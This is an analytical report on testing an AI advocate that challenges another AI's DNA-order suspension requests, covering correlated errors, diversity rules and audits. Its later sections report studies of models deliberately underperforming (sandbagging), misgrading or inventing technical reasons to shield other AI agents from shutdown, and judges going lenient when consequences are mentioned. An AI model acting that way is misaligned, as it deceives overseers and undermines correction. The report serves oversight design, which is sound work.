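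In the DNA case, the true concept might be that a match is dangerous only if the shared stretch helps make the pathogen harmful, and the mistaken concept that any match is dangerous. Suppose that after reading the file, both systems favour the mistaken concept by odds of 3 to 1. Both write that the order is dangerous, a statement four times as likely under the mistaken concept as under the true one. After they read both statements, the odds rise to 3 × 4 × 4, or 48 to 1. Their confidence in the mistaken concept has gone from 75% to 98%, although neither has received any new information about the sequence.

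If the advocate instead started out favouring the true concept by 3 to 1 and wrote that the order was harmless, its statement and the prevention AI's would cancel out, and it would keep its view. Discussion can preserve an existing disagreement, but in this model it doesn't create one between systems that start with the same error.

Estornell and Liu prove that, under their assumptions, average accuracy at the end of a debate between models falls as more of the models share a misconception. They also say that adding models is unlikely to help, because a misconception learned from training data will probably turn up in other models trained on similar data.

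Experiments with cooperating models support the same conclusion. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), panels of similar models debated 200 questions, and the majority was initially wrong on 48. Debate corrected five of these majorities but turned six of the 152 correct ones wrong. *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* (2025) studied coding tasks. Of the failures where agents agreed too readily, it attributed 49% to an incorrect assumption the agents had shared before the debate.

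These models were trying to agree on an answer, whereas a liberty advocate is told to attack one. An instruction to propose a narrower definition might bring out an alternative that the advocate would otherwise consider too unlikely to mention. One of Estornell and Liu's remedies similarly has a model look for misconceptions in the answers and try to refute them, and they report that their remedies improved results on four sets of test questions. The theory is a good reason not to rely on ordinary discussion, but it doesn't show that an advocate with the right instructions would fail, so the appointing body has to test such an advocate on real files.

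### Measuring the rate for a candidate

The test starts with the prevention AI's confirmed errors. These are requests that an appeal, a later investigation or a human audit has shown to be materially flawed. Before the system goes into service, the agency can have it draft requests on past orders and ask specialists to check the drafts. The agency should use errors from the version it plans to run, since an update may remove old mistakes and introduce new ones. The test also needs more sound requests than flawed ones, so that a candidate advocate cannot score well by objecting to everything.

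People then write down the flaw in each request before they see any candidate's response. The description needs to be specific enough to score, such as "the definition covers harmless relatives of the listed pathogen" rather than "the evidence is weak". A third AI system could save people the long task of reading a thousand files, but it may miss the same flaws as the candidates. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Using a different type of system may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and AI systems built for making decisions.

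Next, the candidate reviews the mixture of flawed and sound files without knowing which are which or how earlier cases ended. None of the files should have been in its training data. The agency can run the test twice, first with the evidence alone and then with the prevention AI's argument added. If the candidate notices a flaw on the first run but drops it on the second, the cause is probably conformity rather than a shared blind spot.

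The test should also use the instructions the advocate will have in service, because their wording can change the result a great deal. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well models detect errors in chains of reasoning. Under a generic prompt, the models noticed 31% of omissions. When the prompt listed the types of error to look for, they noticed 79%, and the false alarm rate was 20% in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the models then raised false alarms on half of the sound chains. Many overbroad definitions are omissions of this kind, because the file never mentions the harmless relatives. An agency could make a candidate look much better or worse by changing one paragraph of the candidate's instructions. The agency should settle the instructions before the test and publish the rate of false objections next to the miss rate.

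An objection counts as a catch only if it identifies the flaw that the human labellers wrote down. For example, if the labelled flaw is a wrong definition, an objection about delay counts as a miss. People should check any other flaws the candidate raises, because the labellers may have overlooked a real one.

Running each file several times also helps, since a model's output varies. A conditional miss rate of 60% could mean that the advocate has a 60% chance of missing any given flaw, in which case three independent attempts would reduce the number of flawed requests that get through from 120 to about 43. It could also mean that the advocate always misses the same 120 flaws and always catches the other 80, so repetition would achieve nothing. Han shows that two verdicts on each error are enough to estimate how strongly the failures of repeated attempts are correlated. In one of Han's simulations,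 half of the answers were initially wrong and each check let 30% of those through. Assuming independence gave a failure rate of 0.24% after five checks, but the true rate was 4.7%.

The agency reports the conditional miss rate with an exact 95% confidence interval. If the candidate misses 30 of 50 confirmed errors, the rate is 60% and the interval runs from about 45% to 74%. With 120 misses in 200, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. Even a candidate that catches all 50 could have a true miss rate of up to about 7%. These intervals assume that the errors are independent. If 30 of the 50 requests use the same bad definition, they are closer to one test of the advocate than to 30, and the real uncertainty is greater. A breakdown by type of flaw shows how many of the errors are repeats.

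A candidate advocate may have a high miss rate because the flaws are hard to find, rather than because it shares a blind spot with the prevention AI. Evaluators should therefore give the same files to a reference advocate, either a human team or an unrelated AI, and compare the results. If the candidate misses 60% of the flaws and the reference advocate misses 20%, the candidate is missing flaws that others can find. If both miss 60%, replacing the candidate with the reference advocate might not help.

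### Flaws that nobody has found

The largest problem with this test is that it can include only flaws that somebody has noticed. Suppose there are 200 flawed requests in a year, and people have confirmed 100 of them. The advocate misses 40 of those 100, so the agency reports a conditional miss rate of 40%. If the advocate also misses 80 of the 100 that nobody has noticed, its real rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

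How the agency confirms errors affects the size of this gap. If it learns of a flaw only when the current advocate objects, the advocate will appear to have missed nothing. The agency would do better to draw a random sample of approved requests and give each one a slow, expensive investigation, in which specialists can question the laboratory and test the sequence. Because its objections don't affect which requests are chosen, the sample can reveal flaws the advocate missed.

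A list of flaws from one human expert, like a list from one AI model, is likely to be incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared a human evaluator with AI models at finding errors in the statistics and results of cancer research papers. The evaluator found four errors in the presentation of results, and the models caught only one of them, a miscalculated percentage. But three of the models found errors that the evaluator had missed.

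People may share some of the models' blind spots. According to Spiro, before ChatGPT appeared, people on Metaculus tended to overestimate the likelihood of events in the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation covers only five subject areas and could be due to chance, but it is consistent with models learning from what people write. Biologists who learned from the same screening guidance as the two AI systems may accept the same overbroad definition.

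Two teams working separately can provide a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. If one team finds 40 flaws in the sample and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, the standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping. It assumes that the teams' discoveries are independent. Two teams with the same training will find too many of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. One of the teams should therefore include people who did not learn from the agency's guidance, such as scientists from the affected laboratories. Those scientists have an interest in finding flaws, so someone else should confirm what they report.

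Even with these precautions, the flaws hardest for people to find will be underrepresented in the test. If the advocate tends to miss those flaws too, its measured miss rate will be too low. An agency that measures 40% should plan for more than 80 of its 200 flawed requests to get through.

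## Setting diversity requirements for the advocate

A test on confirmed errors leaves out flaws that nobody has found. The appointing body has to judge the risk of sharing those from how the two systems were developed, because they are less likely to share a mistake if they have no common source for it. A diversity requirement specifies which parts of its development the advocate may have in common with the prevention AI. This requirement supplements the measured conditional miss rate but cannot replace it, because systems with separate origins sometimes make the same mistakes.

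### What two systems can have in common

| Shared layer | Error it can pass to both systems | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | A mistake common in published text, such as treating every match to a listed pathogen as dangerous | Very little, because developers rarely publish the full data |
| Base model | Gaps in what the model recognises | Whether the weights match, if the outsider can inspect both; otherwise only the developer's word |
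| Teacher models, whose output trained both | The teacher's wrong labels, and possibly its preferences | Training records, if the contract allows an audit |
| Value and safety tuning | Too much weight on caution, or silence about genome details | Published policies and behaviour on test cases, but seldom the tuning data |
| Human raters | A habit of rewarding alarming answers, picked up from one set of instructions | The instructions and the contractor's name, if the developer discloses them |
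| Retrieval sources | An outdated guideline that both systems look up | Almost everything, from the search logs |
| Case file | Missing evidence, such as the harmless relatives | Everything the agency put in; finding what it left out takes independent research |

The agency controls the last two layers, and a rule about developers doesn't cover them. An advocate from an unrelated company will still overlook the harmless relatives if it searches the same guidance and reads only the prevention AI's file.

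Sharing a base model can make two systems more likely to miss the same flaw. Suppose that half of all base models produce systems that miss a certain flaw 10% of the time, and the other half produce systems that miss it 50% of the time, for an average of 30%. Two systems with independently chosen base models both miss the flaw 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Two systems with the same base model both miss it 13% of the time (the average of 0.1² and 0.5²). *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives the general result that sharing a base model never lowers the rate of joint error. It adds that repeating only the later tuning cannot generally repair a blind spot that comes from the base model. The comparison assumes that base models are trained independently, but real ones learn from much of the same public text.

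Teacher models are harder to assess. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, so two systems with the same teacher can learn the same errors. If one teacher labelled 10,000 DNA orders for both systems and called every match dangerous, both would learn its overbroad definition of danger.

Models could also come to share traits through subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. In Cloud and colleagues' original experiments, a teacher that preferred a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained students on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The students' preference for the teacher's animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike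 of it, so an auditor reading the training text would find nothing wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning occurs between different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, detected it in every combination they tried, including models with different starting weights, training text, size and architecture, but it was usually much weaker when the models differed. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher ended with a stronger preference than every control student, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a similar gap. After training on numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats,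 another Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models.

Skills may also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions. A student trained on the teacher's answers became about 17 points better at counting letters if it had the same base model as the teacher, but did not improve if it had a different one.

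This evidence bears only indirectly on a liberty advocate. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, and that it disappeared when they tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues did see it with all the weights tuned, though in a very small model. Most of the experiments concern favourite animals, and none shows that a teacher's excessive caution about pathogens would spread in the same way. Testing a student for the teacher's exact trait might also fail, since Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a similar trait instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to read the acquired trait from the changes to the student's weights, but an outside auditor seldom has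 access to the weights.

On this evidence, the appointing body should require developers to disclose every teacher model and should reject any pair that shares both a base model and a teacher. The experiments do not justify a ban on all shared teachers, and such a ban might leave no candidates. However, a teacher can also pass on its errors directly through wrong labels, which justifies a narrower ban on sharing a teacher for threat assessment.

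There is even less evidence on the tuning and the raters. Spiro suggests that overlapping web text and similar tuning on human feedback could explain why models from three companies made such similar forecasting errors, but does not test either explanation.

### Why a different provider is not enough

Requiring the advocate to come from a different company is the simplest diversity rule, but it may not prevent shared blind spots. The error-correlation studies show that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and on some tasks changing the company makes almost no difference. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) had models estimate the coefficients of small statistical problems. The correlation between errors was 0.986 for two Gemini models and 0.957 for Claude Opus 4.7 and one of those Gemini models. The task is narrow, with only 34 coefficients.

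In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) call company labels a weak proxy for independence and propose measuring how different models are by comparing their writing. They use "generative process" to mean whatever produces a model's output, including its weights, tuning and instructions. They cannot observe that process in a proprietary model, so they infer how much two processes differ by testing how well a compression program can exploit patterns shared by the two models' texts.

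They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each. For a pair of texts *x* and *y*, with *C* standing for the compressed length, the distance is:

(*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}

If each text compresses to 600 bytes and the two together compress to 660, the second adds little new information, and the distance is 0.1. If they compress together to 900 bytes, the distance is 0.5. Some of this distance reflects only which characters the models use and how often. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distances that they could not predict from the shuffled texts.

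They then checked the measure against failures on other tasks. The same models answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For every pair, the researchers took the cases where at least one model was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this for chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how likely each wrong answer was. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer failures. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after the researchers controlled for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The excess of shared failures over chance was 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs and 0.086 in the most different, a drop of 48%. Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning showed no such drop.

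This is a weak guide to any single pair, because a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank that remains after the controls. With ability as the only control, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.14, depending on how the researchers adjusted for ability. Some agreement on multiple-choice questions may also come from a bias toward certain answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that this bias was the largest common pattern across 24 models beyond overall skill, although that result depended on one small model. Tieman and Markou did not compare their measure with a rule about companies, or test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

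Still, the measure needs only samples of text, so an agency could use it to draw up a shortlist when developers refuse to disclose lineage. The agency would then test the shortlisted candidates on the prevention AI's confirmed errors. Even the most dissimilar pairs in the study failed together more often than chance would predict, so candidates that score well on the measure would still need this test.

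### Lessons from software and nuclear engineering

Software engineers relied on something like the different-company rule decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

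Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests.

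Drawing programmers from separate institutions gave little protection against shared failures. A California program that failed fewer than one test in a thousand overall failed all 323 tests that one Virginia program failed. In the terms used for the advocate, its conditional miss rate was 100%. Some programmers in the study made the same geometry mistake when checking whether three points lay on a line. They looked for one angle and forgot that another also qualifies.

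Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covers only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson do not claim that multiple versions are useless. They conclude that engineers should look for common causes of failure and design against them rather than rely on chance to produce diversity.

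Eckhardt and Lee had already shown in 1985 that such failures can arise without any contact between the programmers, because some inputs are harder than others. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, the chance that two such programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. For the same average failure rate, programs therefore fail together more often when difficulty varies more between inputs. The calculation is the same as for the base model, with hard inputs in place of bad base models.

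The effect on the advocate could be large. Suppose any competent system misses 5% of the easy flaws and 80% of the hard ones, and one flaw in five is hard. Each system then misses 20% of all flaws, and 13% are missed by both. The advocate therefore misses 65% of the flaws that got past the prevention AI, even if the two systems share no layer of lineage. Replacing the advocate with another unrelated model would not lower that figure. The agency would need an advocate that finds different flaws hard to detect. For example, a team that can telephone the laboratory may easily discover the harmless relatives.

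Nuclear regulators have turned this experience into rules. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) deals with common-cause failure, in which one hidden defect disables several safety systems at once. It lists identical requirements, identical copies of software and unrecognised dependencies as sources of vulnerability. A plant that relies on diversity must show that each part can perform the safety function alone, that the parts do not depend on shared components or resources, and that no engineering or maintenance tool could disable them all. Periodic checks must confirm that each part still works. An AI system that prepares updates or test cases for both the prevention AI and the advocate would be the equivalent of a shared maintenance tool.

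The guidance mentions one numerical method for scoring diversity, which nobody had benchmarked, and advises against using it as the sole justification. The same advice applies to the compression measure. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), an earlier report for the regulator, describes how to look for shared weaknesses by first assuming that a common failure has occurred. An agency could do the same on paper by supposing that both AI systems have the wrong definition of a dangerous sequence and asking who would notice.

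The comparison has limits. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) warned that regulators in other industries generally had no equivalent policy, because they approached safety differently. Engineers can also often fall back on a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. A disputed DNA order has no safe state, since refusing a suspension may permit an outbreak and granting one may stop a vaccine. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. An agency can measure a miss rate of 30% with a few hundred files, but it should distrust any claim that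 two systems would both miss only one flaw in a million.

### Choosing among the alternatives

An advocate built on another developer's model usually has a different base model and tuning from the prevention AI, and perhaps different raters. The two models still share much of their pretraining data and may share some teacher models. For most agencies, another developer's model is the sensible starting point if its conditional miss rate is lower than that of a model from the prevention AI's developer.

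A cheaper option is to retrain the prevention AI's base model on liberty-side material, such as court rulings, laboratories' complaints and records of mistaken suspensions. This could teach the advocate arguments about research freedom and the particular flaws that appear in the material, but it is unlikely to help with flaws that the base model cannot recognise and the material never mentions. Instructing a copy of the prevention AI to oppose the original is cheaper still. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) argue that an opposing role makes a model produce points it would otherwise be unlikely to raise, but they do not test this conceptual claim with an experiment.

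Advocates of different lineage can catch flaws that the others miss. In the DNA example, the first advocate misses 120 of the 200 flawed requests. If a second catches 70% of those 120, it finds 84, and wrongful approvals fall to 36. The 70% must be measured on the flaws that the first advocate missed. A second advocate that catches 70% of all 200 could find the 80 that the first already caught and only 60 others, which would leave 60 wrongful approvals. Even when the right rate is measured, the estimate is rough. If the second advocate catches 84 of 120 in a test, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 78%, or between 26 and 47 wrongful approvals a year.

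More advocates also raise more mistaken objections. If each advocate wrongly objects to 10% of the 800 sound requests, one advocate objects to 80 of them. Two advocates object to up to 160 between them, or 152 if their mistakes are independent.

A human team with AI tools differs most from the prevention AI. Its members can question the laboratory, and tasks that are hard for both AI systems may be easy for them. But at two working days per file, 1,000 requests would occupy about nine people full time. The team may also have learned from the same guidance as the prevention AI, or use tools of the same lineage. It is probably best used to examine every new definition of a threat and a random sample of ordinary requests, while a model from another developer reads every file.

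Requiring diversity may mean accepting a less able advocate, but a weaker advocate can still be the better addition. The first advocate missed 120 of the 200 flaws. Suppose a close relative of it catches 110 of the 200, but the first had already caught 74 of those. The relative adds only 36, which leaves 84 uncaught. An unrelated model that catches just 45% of flaws of every sort finds 90 of the 200, but 54 of those are ones the first missed, which leaves 66. The weaker model must still argue well enough for the adjudicator to follow the point. Human editors could help with that, but not if the model were too weak to compare sequences at all.

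Few developers can build a model close to the most capable ones, so a strict diversity rule may leave one candidate or none. Adding smaller suppliers may not help if they trained their models on the larger suppliers' output. Security concerns narrow the choice further. The agency can reduce the risk of leaks by dividing the file, because reviewers can often judge whether a definition is too broad without seeing the full sequence or the intelligence behind the request.

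If the agency cannot find an advocate that differs enough from the prevention AI, it can instead limit the damage a shared failure would cause. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts this approach if a plant shows that the consequences of such a failure stay within set limits. For laboratories, the equivalent is a short suspension that expires unless somebody with a different background has reviewed it.

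### A model requirement

The thresholds below fit the invented docket. A real agency would set them based on how much harm a wrongful suspension causes and how many confirmed errors the agency has.

1. The developers of both systems disclose the base model, teacher models, rating contractors and main data sources of each, and let an auditor check the training records. The agency treats any layer they do not disclose as shared.
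2. The advocate has a different base model from the prevention AI, and a different developer tunes it. No teacher model supplied threat assessments for training both.
3. The advocate can search biological literature outside the agency's guidance. It files a preliminary analysis of the evidence before it reads the prevention AI's argument. No single AI tool prepares updates or test cases for both systems.
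4. The agency tests the advocate, or all the advocates together, on at least 200 confirmed errors of the current prevention AI, counting repeats of one defect once. The upper end of the 95% interval for the share they miss is below 25%. (Missing 36 of 200 passes, with an interval of about 13% to 24%. Missing 40 fails.)
5. On at least 400 sound requests, mixed with the flawed ones, the advocates together object wrongly to no more than 20%.
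6. Each additional advocate catches at least half of the confirmed errors that the others miss.
7. The agency repeats these tests before an update to any of the systems takes effect, and at least every six months, adding the errors it has confirmed since the last test.
8. If the advocates fail a test, no suspension lasts longer than 14 days unless a human team has reviewed the file without using a model from the prevention AI's developer or the advocates' developers.

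## Testing whether the advocate argues as well as it can

An advocate can meet every diversity requirement and still file weak objections. The screening agency counts a flaw as missed whenever the advocate's filing leaves it out, even if the advocate could have argued it.

A capable advocate might hold back because its values favour the other side, because it wants to protect the prevention AI from the consequences of losing, or because it deliberately underperforms for some aim of its own, such as avoiding retraining. Researchers have seen models argue less persuasively against their own views, although other explanations are possible. In staged scenarios, models have also misgraded other models to protect them. The main evidence on deliberate underperformance comes from models trained to do it, so the idea that an advocate would do it unprompted is conjecture.

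### An advocate that favours the other side

The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues is the closest evidence on how a model would argue as the laboratories' advocate if the developer supplying it had tuned its models to value prevention. They began with 300 questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should operate on an uninsured patient and pay for the supplies, and 50 were disputed matters of opinion. They put each question to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash five times, took each model's most frequent answer as its prior view, and then reworded the question. They dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

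Every pair of models then debated these questions, with three turns of about 200 words for each side. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner. In a second format, called consultancy, one model argued alone and the judge questioned it.

When both debaters wrote simultaneously, o3 won 69% of its debates against GPT-4o, 61% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude won 63% against Gemini and 56% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 56% against Gemini. Each model argued both sides in these debates, so the figures compare models rather than sides. To compare sides, Carro and colleagues treated each model as two players, one arguing its prior view and one opposing it, and gave each player an Elo rating. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings and won more consultancies when they argued their own view.

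The gap varied by model. In debates where the models took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had nearly the same rating when each argued its own view, but Claude's overall rating was much lower because it argued so badly against its own view. An agency that chose an advocate by overall persuasiveness could miss such a weakness on the one side the advocate has to argue.

The judge may account for part of the gap. It chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, and Carro and colleagues conclude that its own views probably mattered a good deal. If it shared the debaters' views, they would win more often when defending those views, even if they argued both sides equally well. Some sides are also easier to defend, as in the question of whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have. Every model argued both sides, which makes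 the comparison between models fair but doesn't make the two sides equally easy to defend.

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that a single model had written for opposite sides of a question. GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments against that model's own view for relevance, clarity and evidence, and found them slightly more aggressive. The researchers suggest this may be because lying takes effort, which often leads people to tell longer and more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far this applies to AI.

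A reviewer who graded only the writing might see nothing wrong with the losing filings of an advocate tuned to value prevention. The agency needs to know whether those filings contained the decisive point. If they did, the adjudicator may share the advocate's caution, and a better advocate might not change the result.

Carro and colleagues also let models choose which side to defend. The models often argued against their own prior view when a description of the judge suggested that the judge would disagree with it, but they rarely did so without the description. This made sense because they had been told to win. A liberty advocate makes a similar choice when it decides whether to concede, and it might concede more often if the file shows that the adjudicator approves nearly everything. The agency can test for this by giving the advocate the same files with and without the adjudicator's record.

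### When everyone knows the opponent is playing a role

Psychologists have studied a related problem in human groups where a devil's advocate argues an assigned position. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared genuine dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one held the assigned view, knew that another rejected it, and did not know what the third believed. People who heard a genuine dissenter proposed more and better solutions than people who heard any of the devil's advocates. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

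Better arguments don't seem to explain the difference. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on a compensation case in which participants read identical arguments from a dissenter. The experiment varied only whether the dissenter believed the arguments or had agreed to play devil's advocate. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking and that nobody can argue properly with someone who is pretending.

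A later experiment on business decisions had a similar result. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others didn't, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they preferred.

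Some evidence favours giving the role to an AI. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people struggled to argue points they didn't believe and produced superficial objections. It also describes a study in which a language model challenged groups making predictions about risk and, under certain conditions, improved their decisions.

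Most of these experiments measure how an audience reacts, which can't be tested by studying the advocate alone. The adjudicator will always know that someone assigned the advocate its side, and may discount its arguments on questions of value for that reason. The effect is probably smallest for claims the adjudicator can check, such as whether harmless bacteria carry a flagged sequence. The same objection might prompt more thought if it came from a laboratory about to lose its DNA supply, so the agency could let the laboratory file a short statement. The agency could also choose a panel whose members really disagree about such restrictions.

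### Going easy on the prevention AI

If the advocate wins often, the agency may retrain or replace the prevention AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., ICML 2026) examined whether a model protects another AI system when honest work would lead to that system's shutdown.

In two of their scenarios, the model under test graded another AI agent. In one, it summarised a year of financial results for the agent and gave the agent a grade from A to C. The results showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines required a C, which would trigger a shutdown. In the other, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers had chosen so that an accurate score would fall below the shutdown threshold. Nobody asked the model to protect the agent. As a control, the researchers varied the record of how well the model and the agent had worked together, with a trust score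 of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. They also measured misgrading against a baseline instead of counting every wrong grade as protection.

All eight models protected the other agent in some way, sometimes by putting deliberate errors in their reports. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly, and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. Potter and colleagues report rates of up to 99%, but that figure covers all the protective behaviours, including interference with the shutdown, so it is little guide to how often models misgraded.

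Other researchers repeated part of the study with five of the models. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* confirms that models favoured the other agent, especially when the record showed a good relationship, but it does not confirm the size of the effect. The new rates were within 10 percentage points of the original ones for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Potter's team also got different results when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again. A rate measured on one version of a model may therefore be out of date by the time an agency relies on it.

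The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as much as the AI, which is evidence against a special loyalty between AI systems. The result fits a general aversion to harming others, another explanation from Potter's team, quoted in Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026). Such an aversion could make an advocate go easy on the prevention AI, but could also make it argue harder for a laboratory that faces suspension.

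These scenarios were artificial, in that honest grading led straight to a shutdown and the company's files drew attention to the relationship between the two agents. Kahn describes research by Google DeepMind in which models almost entirely stopped scheming to preserve themselves when the prompts no longer stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Even so, a file on a DNA order would not normally include a trust score for the prevention AI or a warning about its shutdown.

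Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test in *Context Over Content*. Three models judged the safety of 1,520 responses under each of four prompts, which differed in one sentence. One prompt gave no consequences for the scores. The others stated that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users. In the largest change, one judge flagged 23.3% of the subtly harmful responses instead of 33.1%.

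That drop came with the promise of release, which threatened nobody. With the threat of shutdown, the same judge's rate fell by only 2.3 points. Mentioning any consequence may make a judge more lenient, so the result is weak evidence that models protect each other. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of their 72 comparisons showed leniency or no change. In some of those 58, the judge had already flagged nothing and could not become more lenient, so the count overstates how consistent the effect was.

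One of the judges wrote out its reasoning, but a keyword search of 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences. An advocate's reasoning might therefore not reveal why it went easy on its opponent. It is safer to keep any mention of what happens to either system out of the file.

### What auditors could detect

An agency might hire auditors to find out whether a candidate is deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well auditors could do this. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two without training any of the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would get 2.5 right on average. It missed one of the underperforming models and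 wrongly flagged all three that weren't underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors caught the one they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

Reading the models' answers and trying different prompts had mostly worked in a practice round with simpler models. In the main exercise, these methods missed real underperformance and produced many false alarms, because harmless quirks in the honest models looked suspicious. The auditors also used probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes worked better and correctly identified one underperforming model, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found the results hard to interpret.

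The most effective method was to train the model on a correct answer to a question from the test. A single example restored full performance in every underperforming model, but examples from other tests did not work. Training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

The study involved only ten models, including those in the practice round, and one team of auditors. The tests had clear right answers, and the researchers warn that underperformance may be harder to detect in open-ended work such as an advocate's. A model that developed its own reasons for underperforming might also leave traces in its reasoning that the models trained to underperform did not, or resist the training that worked on them.

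However, the screening agency doesn't have to prove intent. If training on a few good examples makes the advocate's objections stronger, the agency can use the trained version after retesting it, whatever the reason for the improvement. It should be slower to reject a candidate on suspicion, because an agency that followed the auditors' first verdicts would have rejected all three honest models and kept one that was underperforming.

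### Planted flaws and swapped sides

The agency can test the advocate's performance directly by planting known flaws in requests and seeing how it handles them. It starts with 60 past requests that specialists consider sound and puts one flaw into each. An easy flaw might be a suspension that exceeds the legal maximum stated elsewhere in the file. A harder one might be evidence about the wrong strain of a pathogen. The hardest might be a definition that covers harmless relatives of the pathogen that the file never mentions. Human reviewers should grade each flaw's difficulty by trying to find it, because people who plant a flaw are bad judges of how obvious it is. The agency could call a flaw easy if at least eight of ten reviewers find it and hard if at most three do.

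The candidate also sees the original version of each file in a separate session. If it raises the same objection to both versions, it gets no credit for finding the flaw. The agency gives the reference advocate the same files, sources and length limits.

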